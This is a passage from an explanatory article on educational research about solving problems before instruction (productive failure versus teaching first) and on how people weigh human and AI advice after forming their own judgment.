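| Looked for patterns in the cases | Lecture | 44% |
| Summarized a textbook chapter | Lecture | 15% |
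| Looked for patterns in the cases | More time with the cases | 17% |

Looking for patterns and hearing the lecture each did little good without the other. The groups were small, but the difference was large.

An easier test might not have shown this benefit. In the first experiment, students got about 93% of true-or-false questions right whether they had analysed the cases or only read about them. The benefit was also more than a generation effect. In the second experiment, students who had analysed the cases and then read a chapter used 44% of the ideas whose patterns they had overlooked, while students who had summarized the chapter used only 26% of the ideas in their own summaries. Finding some of the patterns seems to have prepared students to understand the rest when they read about them.

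Schwartz and Martin (2004), in *Inventing to prepare for future learning*, studied this approach in ninth-grade statistics. Students who tried to invent methods and then received a lecture or similar resource made strong gains in calculation and in their insight into formulas. Schwartz and Martin noted that inventing can look inefficient on its own, because students don't arrive at the standard methods and may do badly on standard tests.

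Manu Kapur, a learning researcher then working in Singapore, introduced productive failure in 2008. In *Designing for Productive Failure in Mathematical Problem Solving*, Kapur and Lee (2009) tried it with seventh-graders learning about average speed. The footballer study followed soon afterwards. Productive failure is one of several designs that put a problem before the lesson.

### What makes a suitable problem?

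*Designing for Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2012) sets out principles for the two phases of a productive failure lesson. In the generation phase, students produce as many solutions as they can, usually in small groups and without hints. In the consolidation phase, the teacher compares those solutions with one another and then with the standard one, explaining where each works and where it fails.

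Most of the design work goes into the problem, which according to Kapur and Roll often takes two or three attempts to get right. Students should be able to make progress in several ways using what they already know, without needing a sudden insight. The arithmetic should be light so they spend their time on ideas. The story should interest them and use an everyday notion they already have intuitions about, such as consistency.

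Students need those intuitions to see for themselves that a solution is unsatisfactory, because nobody tells them whether they are right. That is why the three footballers had the same average and range.

### Two strikers

A simplified version of the footballer problem shows how this works. Over five seasons, striker A scores 10, 14, 14, 14 and 18 goals, while striker B scores 10, 10, 14, 18 and 18. Most people would call A more consistent, since A had three identical seasons and B moved between high and low totals. The hard part is finding a formula that ranks A as more consistent.

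| Measure | A | B | What a student can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14 | 14 | Players can have the same average and very different seasons |
| Range (highest minus lowest) | 8 | 8 | It uses only two seasons and ignores the other three |
| Sum of differences from the mean | 0 | 0 | Good seasons cancel bad ones |
| Total change from season to season | 8 | 8 | It depends on the order of the seasons |
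| Number of seasons at the mean | 3 | 1 | It ignores how far away the other seasons are |
| Average distance from the mean | 1.6 | 3.2 | It uses every season, and nothing cancels |
| Standard deviation | 2.5 | 3.6 | It also gives extra weight to large distances |

The first four measures do not distinguish between the players, so a student who tries them knows that something is missing. The fourth also depends on the order of the seasons, which is easier to see if A's seasons are rearranged as 14, 10, 14, 18, 14. The total change doubles to 16, although A has the same set of season totals.

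Counting the seasons at the mean gives the expected answer here, but only by luck. A striker who scored 6, 14, 14, 14 and 22 would also have three seasons at the mean but would be much less consistent than A. To tell the two apart, a student has to start thinking about how far each season's total is from the mean.

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. A's distances are 4, 0, 0, 0 and 4. Their squares add up to 32, so the average is 6.4 and the standard deviation is about 2.5. B's distances are 4, 4, 0, 4 and 4. Their squares add up to 64, so the average is 12.8 and the standard deviation is about 3.6.

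A student who has struggled with the other measures can see what each step is for. Squaring makes the differences positive, so they no longer cancel out. Dividing by the number of seasons keeps a long career from looking erratic just because it is long. If A repeated the same five seasons, A's squares would add up to 64, the same as B's. Taking the square root converts the result from squared goals back to goals.

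Some students invent the average distance from the mean, which is a sensible measure, so the teacher has to explain what squaring adds. Suppose a third striker scores 12, 12, 14, 16 and 16. The average distance is 1.6, the same as A's, but the standard deviation is 1.8 against A's 2.5, because squaring gives more weight to large distances and A had two seasons four goals away from the mean. A student can reasonably ask whether a club should care more about a few large swings than about several small ones, but one who has only learned the formula is unlikely to.

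### An experiment with two classes

*Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2011) compared two ninth-grade classes, 74 students in all, at a boys' school in Singapore. The same teacher taught both classes for four 55-minute periods. None knew about standard deviation beforehand, and the classes did not differ significantly on a pretest.

In one class, the teacher first explained the standard deviation, worked through several problems and pointed out common mistakes. The students then practised in groups of three, discussed the answers with the teacher and did homework, which the teacher marked. All of them could solve the footballer problem with the formula they had learned.

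The other class spent the first two periods working on the footballer problem in groups of three, without help. The groups produced about seven solutions each, but none found the standard deviation. The class spent the third and fourth periods on consolidation. These students solved fewer problems overall and had no homework.

Both classes then took the same test, with each type of question marked out of 10:

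| Type of question | Problem first | Teaching first |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a standard deviation | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Comparing two sets of data | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Judging flawed measures of spread | 6.1 | 3.0 |

The class that tried the problem first calculated just as well as the class taught first, despite having had less practice. It was also better at judging flawed measures by about 1.4 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for a change in teaching method. The two classes reported being equally engaged, so boredom in the class taught first doesn't explain the result.

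This advantage may overstate the benefit of trying the problem first. Each method was tested on only one class, so some other difference between the classes could be mistaken for an effect of the method. The questions about flawed measures also resembled the problem-first class's practice. One was about sensitivity to the order of the data, which is the weakness of adding up changes from season to season, a method students in that class had invented. As with the generation effect, people do better when the test requires the same mental work as the practice.

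Other experiments answer parts of these objections. In the study with 133 students that Kapur and Roll describe, the test included questions on normalization (adjusting scores from different scales so that they can be compared), which neither group had learned about. The students who had tried the problem first still did better. *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014) reports two studies that randomly assigned students to the methods. Both methods again led to high procedural knowledge, but trying the problem first led to better understanding and better transfer, which is the ability to apply what they had learned to new kinds of problems.

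### The attempt or the teaching?

The two classes in the experiment differed in two ways. One class tried the problem first, and its teacher also compared the students' solutions with the standard one. The other class never saw those solutions. Perhaps seeing seven imperfect measures before the right one would help anyone, even if someone else had thought of them.

Kapur and Bielaczyc tested this with 54 more students in two classes. One class invented solutions as before. The other spent the same two periods studying the seven most common solutions from the first experiment, which the researchers had rewritten as clear worked examples. These students judged whether each solution was a good measure of consistency, ranked them and got help with anything they didn't understand. Both classes then had the same kind of teaching.

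The students who had invented their own solutions scored 4.8 out of 10 on judging flawed measures, against 3.4 for those who had studied other people's solutions. They also scored higher, 7.5 against 5.1, on adding numbers to a set of data without changing its mean or standard deviation. The classes did not differ reliably on the easier questions, where almost everyone did well. Inventing solutions therefore seems to help more than studying other people's, though again this compares one class with another.

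In a third experiment, with 57 students, the teacher gave the teaching-first class a better lesson, which explained all ten points that Kapur and Bielaczyc had listed as necessary for understanding the standard deviation. These included why it measures distance from the mean rather than from the highest score, and how one extreme value affects it. The students who tried the problem first kept an advantage only in judging flawed measures. Good explanation may therefore achieve some of what the attempt does, although differences between the classes in the three experiments make it hard to say how much.

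The teaching afterwards is at least as important as the attempt. The students who analysed Schwartz and Bransford's cases twice, with no lecture, learned little they could use. In 2017 Loibl, Roll and Rummel reviewed the research on problem solving before instruction and concluded that solving problems first helps only if the problem includes contrasting cases or the teaching builds on students' solutions.

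It is also unclear how much students need to struggle. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a meta-analysis of 118 comparisons, looked only at lessons that began with a preparatory activity. Students who tried the problem without help did about as well as students who had hints or other support (*g* = −0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.04). They did somewhat better than students who prepared in other ways, such as studying a worked example, but this difference of 0.22 could be due to chance.

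Most of that help, however, steered students towards the right answer. In Sinha's doctoral thesis, *Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction* (2020), prompts steered some students towards flawed solutions instead. These students appeared to understand the lesson better afterwards than students whose prompts led towards good solutions, and both groups did better than students with no prompts. If this result holds up, guiding students towards well-chosen mistakes helps them learn more than leaving them alone with a hard problem.

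### Three explanations

Loibl, Roll and Rummel proposed that trying a problem first prepares people for a lesson in three connected ways. People recall what they already know about the subject, discover that it isn't enough, and start to notice which features of the problem matter.

If the first of these matters, students who come up with more solutions should learn more from the lesson. In the experiment with 133 students, those who produced more solutions tended to score higher on every type of question. Stronger students might do both, but in two other Singapore schools, the number of solutions still predicted scores after researchers allowed for earlier mathematics grades. However, Loibl and Rummel (2014) found no reliable connection between the number or quality of students' solutions and their later understanding.

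Discovering a gap in their knowledge gives people a reason to listen to the lesson. Someone who has seen that the range can't separate two players knows what a better measure has to do. The evidence for this explanation comes partly from lessons where people can't tell that they have failed. For example, students learning to design a fair experiment need to change one thing at a time, but if they change three, they still get a result that doesn't reveal the mistake. For general skills like this, the pooled evidence slightly favours teaching first. Loibl and Leuders also found that students understand more when the teacher prompts them to explain their errors than when they have to connect the lesson with their attempts by themselves.

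Evidence from physics lessons supports the third explanation, about noticing features. Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011), in *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases*, found that adolescents who heard the procedures and concepts first could miss the deeper structure of the problems. A student who knows that density is mass divided by volume can fill in a worksheet correctly without noticing that every example involves a ratio. Inventing the measure requires the student to find the ratio, which makes them more likely to recognize one in a different topic.

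It is hard to say which explanation matters most, because a well-designed problem involves all three. In the striker problem, students already know about the range, they discover a gap in their knowledge when it fails, and the reason it fails draws their attention to the seasons in the middle.

### Fifty-three studies

The largest summary of this research is a 2021 meta-analysis by Sinha and Kapur. It covers 53 studies, with 166 comparisons of trying a problem first and being taught first. Kapur and Roll count more than 12,000 participants. For understanding and transfer, the average advantage of trying the problem first was *g* = 0.36, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.51. The average student who tried the problem first did better than about 64% of those who were taught first. For carrying out procedures, there was practically no difference (*g* = −0.03).

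Sinha and Kapur also scored each lesson on how closely it followed the design of productive failure, using seven criteria, such as whether the problem allowed several solutions. Lessons that met a given criterion had average effects between 0.37 and 0.58. The most important criteria were evidence that students had produced several solutions, group work, teaching that built on those solutions, and discussion during the teaching.

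This suggests that productive failure works better than loose imitations of it, but the faithful lessons also differed in other ways. Studies that assigned students at random met 32% of the criteria on average, while studies that compared existing classes met 77%, and those classes could also differ in their teachers, prompts and feedback. The average effect was higher in the studies of existing classes, though not significantly. Some of the apparent benefit of a faithful design may therefore come from weaker experimental control. Sinha and Kapur reasonably reply that strict experiments often remove the features that make the design work.

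The advantage of trying the problem first also grew with students' grade level, and children in the second to fifth grades did slightly better when taught first (*g* = −0.09). These children may lack relevant knowledge, or may not yet be good at checking their own solutions. Effects were larger in Asia than elsewhere. Individual experiments, including some careful ones, have found no advantage or have found that teaching first worked better.

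To check for publication bias, Sinha and Kapur compared small studies with big ones and found no sign that the small ones reported larger effects. They also found that, among the statistically significant results, very small *p*-values were much more common than ones just below 0.05. If there were no real effect, the two would be equally common, so this is good evidence that at least some of the effects are real.

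From the same analysis, Sinha and Kapur estimated that the true effect is 0.87, more than twice the observed average of 0.36. It would be unwise to rely on the higher number, because the method uses only statistically significant results. When the effect varies between studies, the estimate therefore tends to reflect the effect in the studies that succeeded. Sinha and Kapur consider the variation here small enough for the estimate to be sound, but 0.36 is the better guide to what a new study would find. Even that may be somewhat high, because they searched only papers that cited Kapur's own work on productive failure and could have missed experiments by researchers outside that tradition.

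Nearly three-quarters of the comparisons involved mathematics or physics, and most of the participants were secondary school students or undergraduates. Sinha and Kapur say the field needs more studies of working professionals to tell whether trying the problem first helps them.

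## When does trying the problem first not help?

Trying a problem first seems to do little for young children, or for anyone learning to carry out a procedure. It is also less reliable when the teaching that follows doesn't address what students tried. It improves conceptual understanding on average, but many experiments found no difference, and in a few, students who were taught first did better. Critics attribute these results to the limits of working memory, while advocates attribute them to lessons that left out parts of the productive failure design. Recent tests have not supported either explanation very well.

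### The limits of working memory

The critics mostly rely on cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began developing in the 1980s. The theory starts from the limits of working memory, in which people can hold and use only about four new items at a time. Things they already know well don't count against this limit, because they can retrieve them from long-term memory.

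Element interactivity, the number of things a person has to hold in mind at once, comes from this theory. Chen and colleagues used it to explain when worked examples help. *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction* (Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2019) gives the example of a forest where thrushes eat slugs and hawks eat thrushes. A pupil can learn each animal's name separately, but must keep three animals and two relationships in mind to predict what happens to the hawks when the number of slugs falls.

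The objection to trying a problem first, which is also the case for worked examples, is that a beginner's search for a method uses up the working memory needed for learning. Someone who has had the lesson can use the problem to practise a method they already have. The theory predicts that beginners will learn complex material better if they are taught before they try the problem. The advantage of being taught first should shrink as they learn more, and may eventually reverse.

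Advocates of productive failure can accept part of this. They expect the attempt to help students learn more from the lesson that follows, not to teach them the standard method. Overload explains why students might learn very little from the attempt, but it is less obvious why overload would reduce what they learn from a lesson that starts after the attempt is over.

### Which light bulb saves the most energy?

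Ashman and colleagues tested the theory's prediction on Year 5 pupils (about ten years old) at an independent school in Victoria, Australia. The pupils had to pick the most "energy saving" of several light bulbs. In one problem, bulb A used 30 joules of electrical energy per second and gave out 15 as light. Bulb B used 20 and gave out 12, and bulb C used 30 and gave out 12. Many pupils choose A because it gives out the most light. The correct answer is B, because dividing the light by the energy used gives 50% for A, 60% for B and 40% for C. The researchers counted eight interacting elements in this problem, twice the usual limit of working memory.

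They randomly assigned 64 pupils to one of two orders. One group spent 15 minutes on a booklet of these problems while the other did unrelated reading. Everyone had a 25-minute lesson together, and then the groups swapped tasks. Six days later, all the pupils took a two-part test. One part had problems like those in the booklet, and the other had transfer problems, which included electric fans and bulbs with irrelevant information.

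A second experiment, with 71 other pupils, made the problems harder by giving the heat from each bulb instead of the light. The pupils first had to subtract the heat from the energy used, which raised the count to twelve elements. This time the test came the next day. Here are the average scores as percentages of the available marks:

| | Teaching first | Problem first | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
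| **Eight elements** | | | |
| Similar problems | 71% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Transfer problems | 41% | 30% | 0.47 |
| **Twelve elements** | | | |
| Similar problems | 65% | 45% | 0.57 |
| Transfer problems | 56% | 38% | 0.56 |

Students who were taught first did better in every comparison, and every difference was statistically significant except the one on transfer problems in the first experiment. Because students were randomly assigned to an order and all received the same lesson, these experiments are a cleaner test of order than the comparisons between whole classes in Singapore.

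The research by Ashman and colleagues is weaker evidence about complexity. They expected that adding elements might extend the advantage of teaching first to transfer problems, and the pattern of significant results seems to fit. But the two effects on transfer, 0.47 and 0.56, are too close to show that the extra elements made any difference. Both versions were also complex by the researchers' own count, and they did not test a simple version, for which the theory allows that trying the problem first might help.

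Practice may be a simpler explanation than overload. The pupils who were taught first spent the next 15 minutes practising the method, while the others read about subjects such as deep-sea organisms. The comparison is fair, because practice is a normal part of teaching first, but the practice could produce this result even if nobody's working memory was overloaded. The marking may have favoured practice too, because pupils earned a mark for each correct calculation as well as for choosing the right bulb, and productive failure is supposed to improve understanding more than calculation.

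### Were the failures fair tests?

Advocates of productive failure also reply that a lesson can put the problem first and still leave out most of the design. The pupils in Victoria sat in rows in a lecture theatre, and their teacher gave a prepared lesson, in which he or she discussed common mistakes but did not work from the pupils' own solutions.

Sinha and Kapur (2019), in *When Productive Failure Fails*, looked for this pattern in earlier research, two years before their meta-analysis. They found 60 comparisons with teaching first that measured understanding or transfer, and checked each one for features of the full design:

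| Result | Comparisons | Evidence of several solutions | Group work | Teaching built on students' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem first better | 36 | 81% | 69% | 64% |
| No significant difference | 17 | 47% | 53% | 35% |
| Teaching first better | 7 | 71% | 0% | 0% |

In all seven comparisons where teaching first did better, students worked alone and the teaching did not build on their solutions. Advocates of productive failure would expect this pattern. Kapur and Bielaczyc published the design principles in 2012, and the seven comparisons come from papers published between 2014 and 2017, so the advocates did not invent these criteria to explain the results. Their explanation is testable because anyone can check a lesson plan against the principles before teaching the lesson.

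The table is inconclusive, though. In 13 of the 36 successes, the teaching did not build on students' solutions either, so that feature can't be essential. The later meta-analysis also found that lessons with more of the features tend to differ in other ways.

Sinha and Kapur offer many other reasons why trying the problem first may have failed in particular studies. Students may care more about showing their ability than about learning, or a pretest may already have made them think about the problem. The lesson may come too long after the attempt, or students may get too little practice afterwards. Each reason is plausible, but with so many to choose from, an advocate can explain almost any disappointing result. These explanations become excuses if researchers look for them only after they know the outcome.

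Cognitive load theory has the same weakness. After worked examples did better in a 2015 experiment but inventing a solution did better in a similar one in 2017, the theory's supporters argued that extra practice in the later experiment had lowered element interactivity. Ashman and colleagues also suggest that trying a problem first leads to better results on conceptual questions because these involve fewer interacting elements. That may be true when a child has to say what an equals sign means, but it is harder to believe of the Singapore students who judged flawed measures of consistency. Their task seems at least as demanding as calculating a standard deviation with a known formula.

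### Adding the missing features

A better test is to add the missing features to the lesson and see whether the benefit appears. Researchers in Germany did this in 2019 with 228 fifth-graders, aged 10 to 12, who were learning about equivalent fractions. Earlier experiments with children had mostly found no benefit from trying a problem first, but those lessons had included neither group work nor a comparison of pupils' solutions with the standard one.

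The problem was about sharing pizzas. In one version, four boys share two salami pizzas and eight girls share four Hawaiian pizzas. The children had to decide whether everyone gets the same amount, and could either draw the pizzas and cut them up or try to calculate with fractions. They spent about 30 minutes on the problem and about 45 on the lesson. In every class, the teacher compared typical wrong or incomplete solutions with the correct one. The researchers randomly assigned nine classes to four arrangements, with the problem before or after the lesson and the children working in pairs or alone.

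Whether children tried the problem first made no significant difference to their understanding of fractions, and accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in their scores. Pairs who tried the problem first did not come up with significantly more ideas than children who tried it alone. The average was only about four ideas across the three steps of the problem.

This counts against the advocates' reply, at least for children of this age, but it isn't decisive. The test was short and its questions did not measure the same thing very consistently, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The teachers also used typical solutions from earlier studies instead of the children's own. That kept the lesson the same for everyone, but some children may not have recognized their own mistake in the solutions they were shown.

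Loibl and Leuders ran into this problem in *Can failure be made productive also in Bayesian reasoning?* (2025). Bayesian reasoning means revising a probability given new evidence, as when a doctor works out how likely a patient who tests positive is to have the disease. Earlier work by Loibl and Rummel had found that students understood variance (the square of the standard deviation) better if they tried a problem first, and better still if the teaching built on typical student solutions. Loibl and Leuders tested whether both results held for Bayesian reasoning. They divided 75 students among four conditions, which varied whether the problem came before or after the teaching and whether the teaching included typical student solutions.

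They found no effect of either. They attribute this to the students recalling what they knew about probability without exploring the problem or realizing that they were missing something. The typical solutions in the lesson also didn't match the ones these students had produced. Both explanations fit the theory of productive failure, but the researchers proposed both after seeing the result. A simpler possibility is that the experiment was too small. With about 37 students for each order, it would detect an effect as large as the meta-analytic average only about one time in three.

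The most encouraging recent result comes from a linear algebra course at ETH Zurich. *Problem-solving before instruction for learning linear algebra in university mathematics* (2025) describes four yearly cohorts who could try preparatory problems before being taught the material. The designers followed the principles of productive failure as closely as a university course allowed, making only minor changes to the course and adding little to students' study time. All four cohorts did better in the final exam than earlier cohorts, with effect sizes from *d* = 0.28 to *d* = 0.59.

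The improvement appeared four years running, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not come from doing the problems before the lectures. The study had no control group, so a change in the exam, the students or the teaching could have contributed. The preparatory problems were also an addition to the course, and students might have gained as much from doing them after the lectures. Among the students who agreed to further analysis, differences in participation explained up to 16% of the variation in exam performance. But participation was voluntary, and keen students tend to do more problems and get better exam results.

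### Does prior knowledge decide the matter?

The two theories also differ on who should benefit from trying first. According to cognitive load theory, beginners need teaching first and more advanced students may not, whereas the theory of productive failure holds that trying first should help both. In *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first*, Chen and Kalyuga (2019) considered prior knowledge, complexity and the type of knowledge as possible reasons for the conflicting results. But most of the available studies involved beginners, which left little evidence about more advanced students.

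In *Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?*, He, Fiorella and Lemons (2025) gave the same material to 367 American undergraduates in introductory biology and 138 in a biochemistry course who had already taken several chemistry courses. The groups' median scores on a test of relevant knowledge were 12 and 16 out of 22, respectively.

The topic was noncovalent interactions, the attractions between parts of molecules that help a protein keep its shape. Students saw a drawing of part of a protein and had to predict how a mutation that replaced one building block with another would affect one of these attractions. They worked on this alone in class for 25 minutes. They also watched 26 minutes of video at home, which explained the topic and compared correct solutions with common student ideas. Within each course, the researchers randomly assigned students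 to start with either the problem or the video.

On later problems of the same kind, the two courses gave opposite results:

| | Problem first | Teaching first |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory biology | 26% | 21% |
| Biochemistry | 39% | 45% |

Both differences were statistically significant but small, at roughly a third and a quarter of a standard deviation. The pattern was the same on a second set of problems, about how a drug binds to a protein, which were less like the ones students had practised. He and colleagues report that neither difference on this second set was significant. For the biochemistry students, however, the *p*-value they print (.44) doesn't match their test statistic, which implies about .04. Teaching first may therefore have had a broader advantage in that course than they conclude.

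Neither theory predicted these results. The biology students, who were beginners, did better when they tried the problem first, although cognitive load theory predicts that this would overload them. The biochemistry students did worse when they tried it first, even though they had more knowledge to draw on. Judging by their low scores, they may still have been novices at this kind of problem, which would explain their result under cognitive load theory. But that would make the biology students' result more puzzling, since they knew even less.

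He and colleagues suggest that the biochemistry students thought they already knew how to solve the problem. If so, they may have answered from habit without noticing what they didn't understand, and then paid less attention to the video. Scores on short quizzes in the video fit this explanation. In the introductory course, students who had tried the problem first did slightly better on the quizzes than those who hadn't, but in the biochemistry course they did slightly worse. The researchers did not measure students' expectations, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, it would matter for professionals, who usually have good reason to think they can solve the problems they face.

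The reversal may also have little to do with knowledge. Within each course, students' scores on the knowledge test did not predict which order suited them better, although the range of scores was narrow. The courses also differed in other ways. In introductory biology, for example, students who tried the problem first had a weekend to watch the video, while the others had one day.

Other studies don't resolve the conflict. He and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zhang and Sweller in which teaching first worked better for novices in middle school physics and worse for advanced students, as cognitive load theory predicts. However, the experiment had only 47 participants. He and colleagues also cite Chowrira and colleagues (2019), who found that trying first helped students at every level in a large biology course, and helped the weakest most. That study used midterm marks to measure what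 students knew, but the marks also reflect how hard students had worked.

### Age, complexity and the goal of the lesson

The case for teaching first is strongest for primary school children. An early experiment found that children understood the equals sign better if they tried problems first, but most similar experiments since have not found this benefit. Children may lack the working memory to keep track of several steps, or the persistence to look for another solution when one fails.

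Researchers can't easily tell whether age itself affects how much students gain from trying a problem first, because they can't give the same problem to different age groups. Ten-year-olds don't know enough to make progress on standard deviation, and sixteen-year-olds have already learned to compare fractions. A ten-year-old who gains nothing from an attempt may be too young for the method or may have had an unsuitable problem.

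There is little direct evidence that complexity explains the other failures. An experiment in introductory college chemistry, described by He and colleagues, used both simple and complex material. Whether students had the problem or the teaching first made no significant difference to their conceptual knowledge with either kind of material. By contrast, Costley, Gorbunova and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 254 university students to have teaching first, a problem first with support, or a problem first without support. The students who had teaching first performed best.

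The number of elements in a problem may matter less than whether students can do anything useful with it. Productive failure requires a problem that students can approach with what they know, so a problem that leaves a beginner completely lost would be a bad choice under either theory.

The goal of the lesson is easier to judge in advance. If students only need to carry out a procedure, they have little reason to struggle with it first. In meta-analysis, the average effect of trying first on learning procedures is close to zero, and some experiments favour teaching first. In one of these, by Loibl and Tillema, students who were taught first became more fluent with the procedure, and delaying the lesson did not by itself improve understanding. Contrasting cases, which had worked well for Schwartz and Bransford, did not help either.

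Trying the problem first is a reasonable choice if the goal is understanding, the students are old enough to make progress on the problem, and the teacher then addresses the solutions they produced. A teacher who can't do that has less reason to expect a benefit. Because the differences in their own experiments were so small, He and colleagues suggest that instructors might do better to concentrate on the quality of their examples, explanations and feedback than on whether the problem or the instruction comes first.

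## What changes when a person judges before seeing advice?

Judging first lets a person weigh the evidence before the advice can influence them, but it also gives them an answer they may be reluctant to give up. Unlike a student in a productive failure lesson, someone who receives AI advice has to work out alone whether to trust their own answer or the AI's.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists have studied judging before seeing advice for decades, mostly with human advisors. Researchers trace the standard experiment, the "judge-advisor system", to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). In the usual version, a person called the judge gives an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, then gives a final one. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used the same three steps with AI advice for decisions with two options,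 such as whether someone in a census earned more than $50,000 a year.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gives the example of a student who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then sees an advisor's estimate of 1830. If the student settles on 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advisor's estimate, so the weight of advice is 20/75, or 0.27. The weight is 0 if the student ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

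A weight of 0.5 would have been much better here. It gives an estimate of 1867.5, and the canal opened in 1869. The student's guess was too late and the advisor's was too early, so averaging them cancels most of the error. Researchers often treat 0.5 as the sensible weight for an independent advisor who is about as accurate as the judge.

The formula doesn't work when the first estimate and the advice are the same, because it divides by zero. But agreement can still make people surer of their answer, even if that answer is wrong. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) criticizes advice research for focusing on people's best guesses and neglecting how likely they think other answers are.

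### How much weight do people give to advice?

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, a tendency they called egocentric discounting. People could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. Advisors also seemed to lose a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

In Yaniv's 2004 experiment, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events and earned a small bonus for each answer that was more accurate than average. The advice they received came from other students picked at random, so it was about as good as their own estimates. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, while the best possible weights, calculated from the true dates, averaged 0.44. The advice cut their average error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that adding the 0.17 difference to every weight would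 have improved accuracy by only another 3 to 6%, so most of the benefit came from giving a second opinion some weight.

Recent experiments have measured how much weight people give AI advice. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 people on a university course to make forecasts for a city, such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which investors chose a pension portfolio. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite a 2022 study of general practitioners who used AI to assess patients' cancer risk. For comparison, *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) covers a Norwegian television game show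 whose contestants sought advice from three sources.

| Who decided | Source of the advice | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Students dating historical events | Another student | 0.27 |
| Students making forecasts for a city | "City AI system" | 0.38 |
| | "Personal AI" | 0.41 |
| | "Human expert" | 0.44 |
| Investors choosing a pension portfolio | AI | 0.41 |
| General practitioners assessing cancer risk | AI | 0.54 |
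| Game show contestants | Three sources | 0.58 |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show whether people trust AI more than they trust other people. The results also depend on how the weights are calculated. When Liu and Sinchaisri fitted a single weight to all the forecasts for each source, the city's AI system had the highest weight (0.65, against 0.55 for each of the others) instead of the lowest. This method gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first estimate. Individuals also varied widely around the averages. In the pension experiment, 77 investors did not change their portfolios, while those who did gave the advice an average weight of 0.51.

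Giving advice little weight is not necessarily a mistake. In a thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery accepts that people in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice. But they bring habits from ordinary life, where trusting other people too much can have serious consequences.

None of these figures shows what would have happened without a first judgment. Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment comes a little closer. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI's estimates influenced the final answers nearly as much as the experts' own earlier estimates did. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment. The experts might have resisted the advice more if they had recorded their own answers right before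 seeing it, but the experiment didn't test this.

### How a first judgment can help

Seeing the advice first can anchor a person's judgment to it. Someone who judges first weighs the evidence without that influence, so their answer and the advice are more likely to have different errors.

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared judging before and after seeing advice in five studies. In some of these, people guessed someone's age from a photograph, and the advice was another person's supposed guess. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, people who saw bad advice first, such as an age of 20 or 60 for a man of 40, tended to stay too close to it. But people who saw good advice first moved away from it. They seem to have treated any advice as a starting point that needed adjustment, which makes a guess worse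 when the advice is already right. People who guessed first avoided both problems and were more accurate overall.

Judging first also helps people notice when they disagree with the advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) points out that advice can change an expert's decision only if it contradicts the expert's own judgment. A radiologist who has already written "no fracture" can see that the AI's "fracture" contradicts it and look at the image again. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first may find it plausible and never realize that they would have said otherwise.

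People can use their own knowledge to judge advice, though not very well. In another of Yaniv's experiments, a computer generated advice by adding or subtracting years from each student's first estimate. Half the advice pointed towards the true date and half away from it. Students gave the helpful advice an average weight of about 0.34 and the unhelpful advice about 0.28.

People also judged advice by how far it was from their own answer. In an experiment with advice from real students, participants who knew more history gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice only 0.17. For participants who knew less, the weights were 0.44 and 0.49. It makes sense for well-informed people to distrust an answer far from their own, because their own is usually close to the truth. But when they are badly wrong, good advice will also be far from their answer, and they may reject it.

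### How a first judgment can hurt

A person's own first answer can also become an anchor. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) argue in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* that anchoring occurs partly because people want to avoid extreme adjustments. In seven studies with 5,279 participants, irrelevant cues about what counted as extreme affected how far people adjusted. For the student who has just written 1905, a change to 1830 may feel extreme, even if the advisor has good reasons for it.

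People may also defend an answer because they have committed to it. Yaniv doubts that this explains the low weights in these experiments, because the students answered privately, earned money for accuracy and did not have to justify changing their minds. Those conditions may not hold at work. A radiologist whose first reading goes on record, for example, may have to explain why it changed, so commitment could matter more there.

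Yaniv prefers the explanation that people know why they chose their own answer, but usually not why the advisor chose a different one, so their own seems better supported. This explains why students who knew more gave less weight to advice, since they could presumably think of more evidence for their own view. The generation effect might make the imbalance worse, if people remember reasons they produced themselves better than reasons they read.

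*Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) tested whether people use advice better when they have no opinion of their own. Sixty-seven students estimated the calories in various foods. One group gave an estimate for each food, saw five other people's estimates and answered again. The other group saw six estimates without knowing what the food was.

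Students who knew which food they were judging kept their first answer in 52.5% of cases, while those who didn't know chose the first estimate on their list in only 12.3%. The students who didn't know felt less confident but were more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories compared with 76 for those who did.

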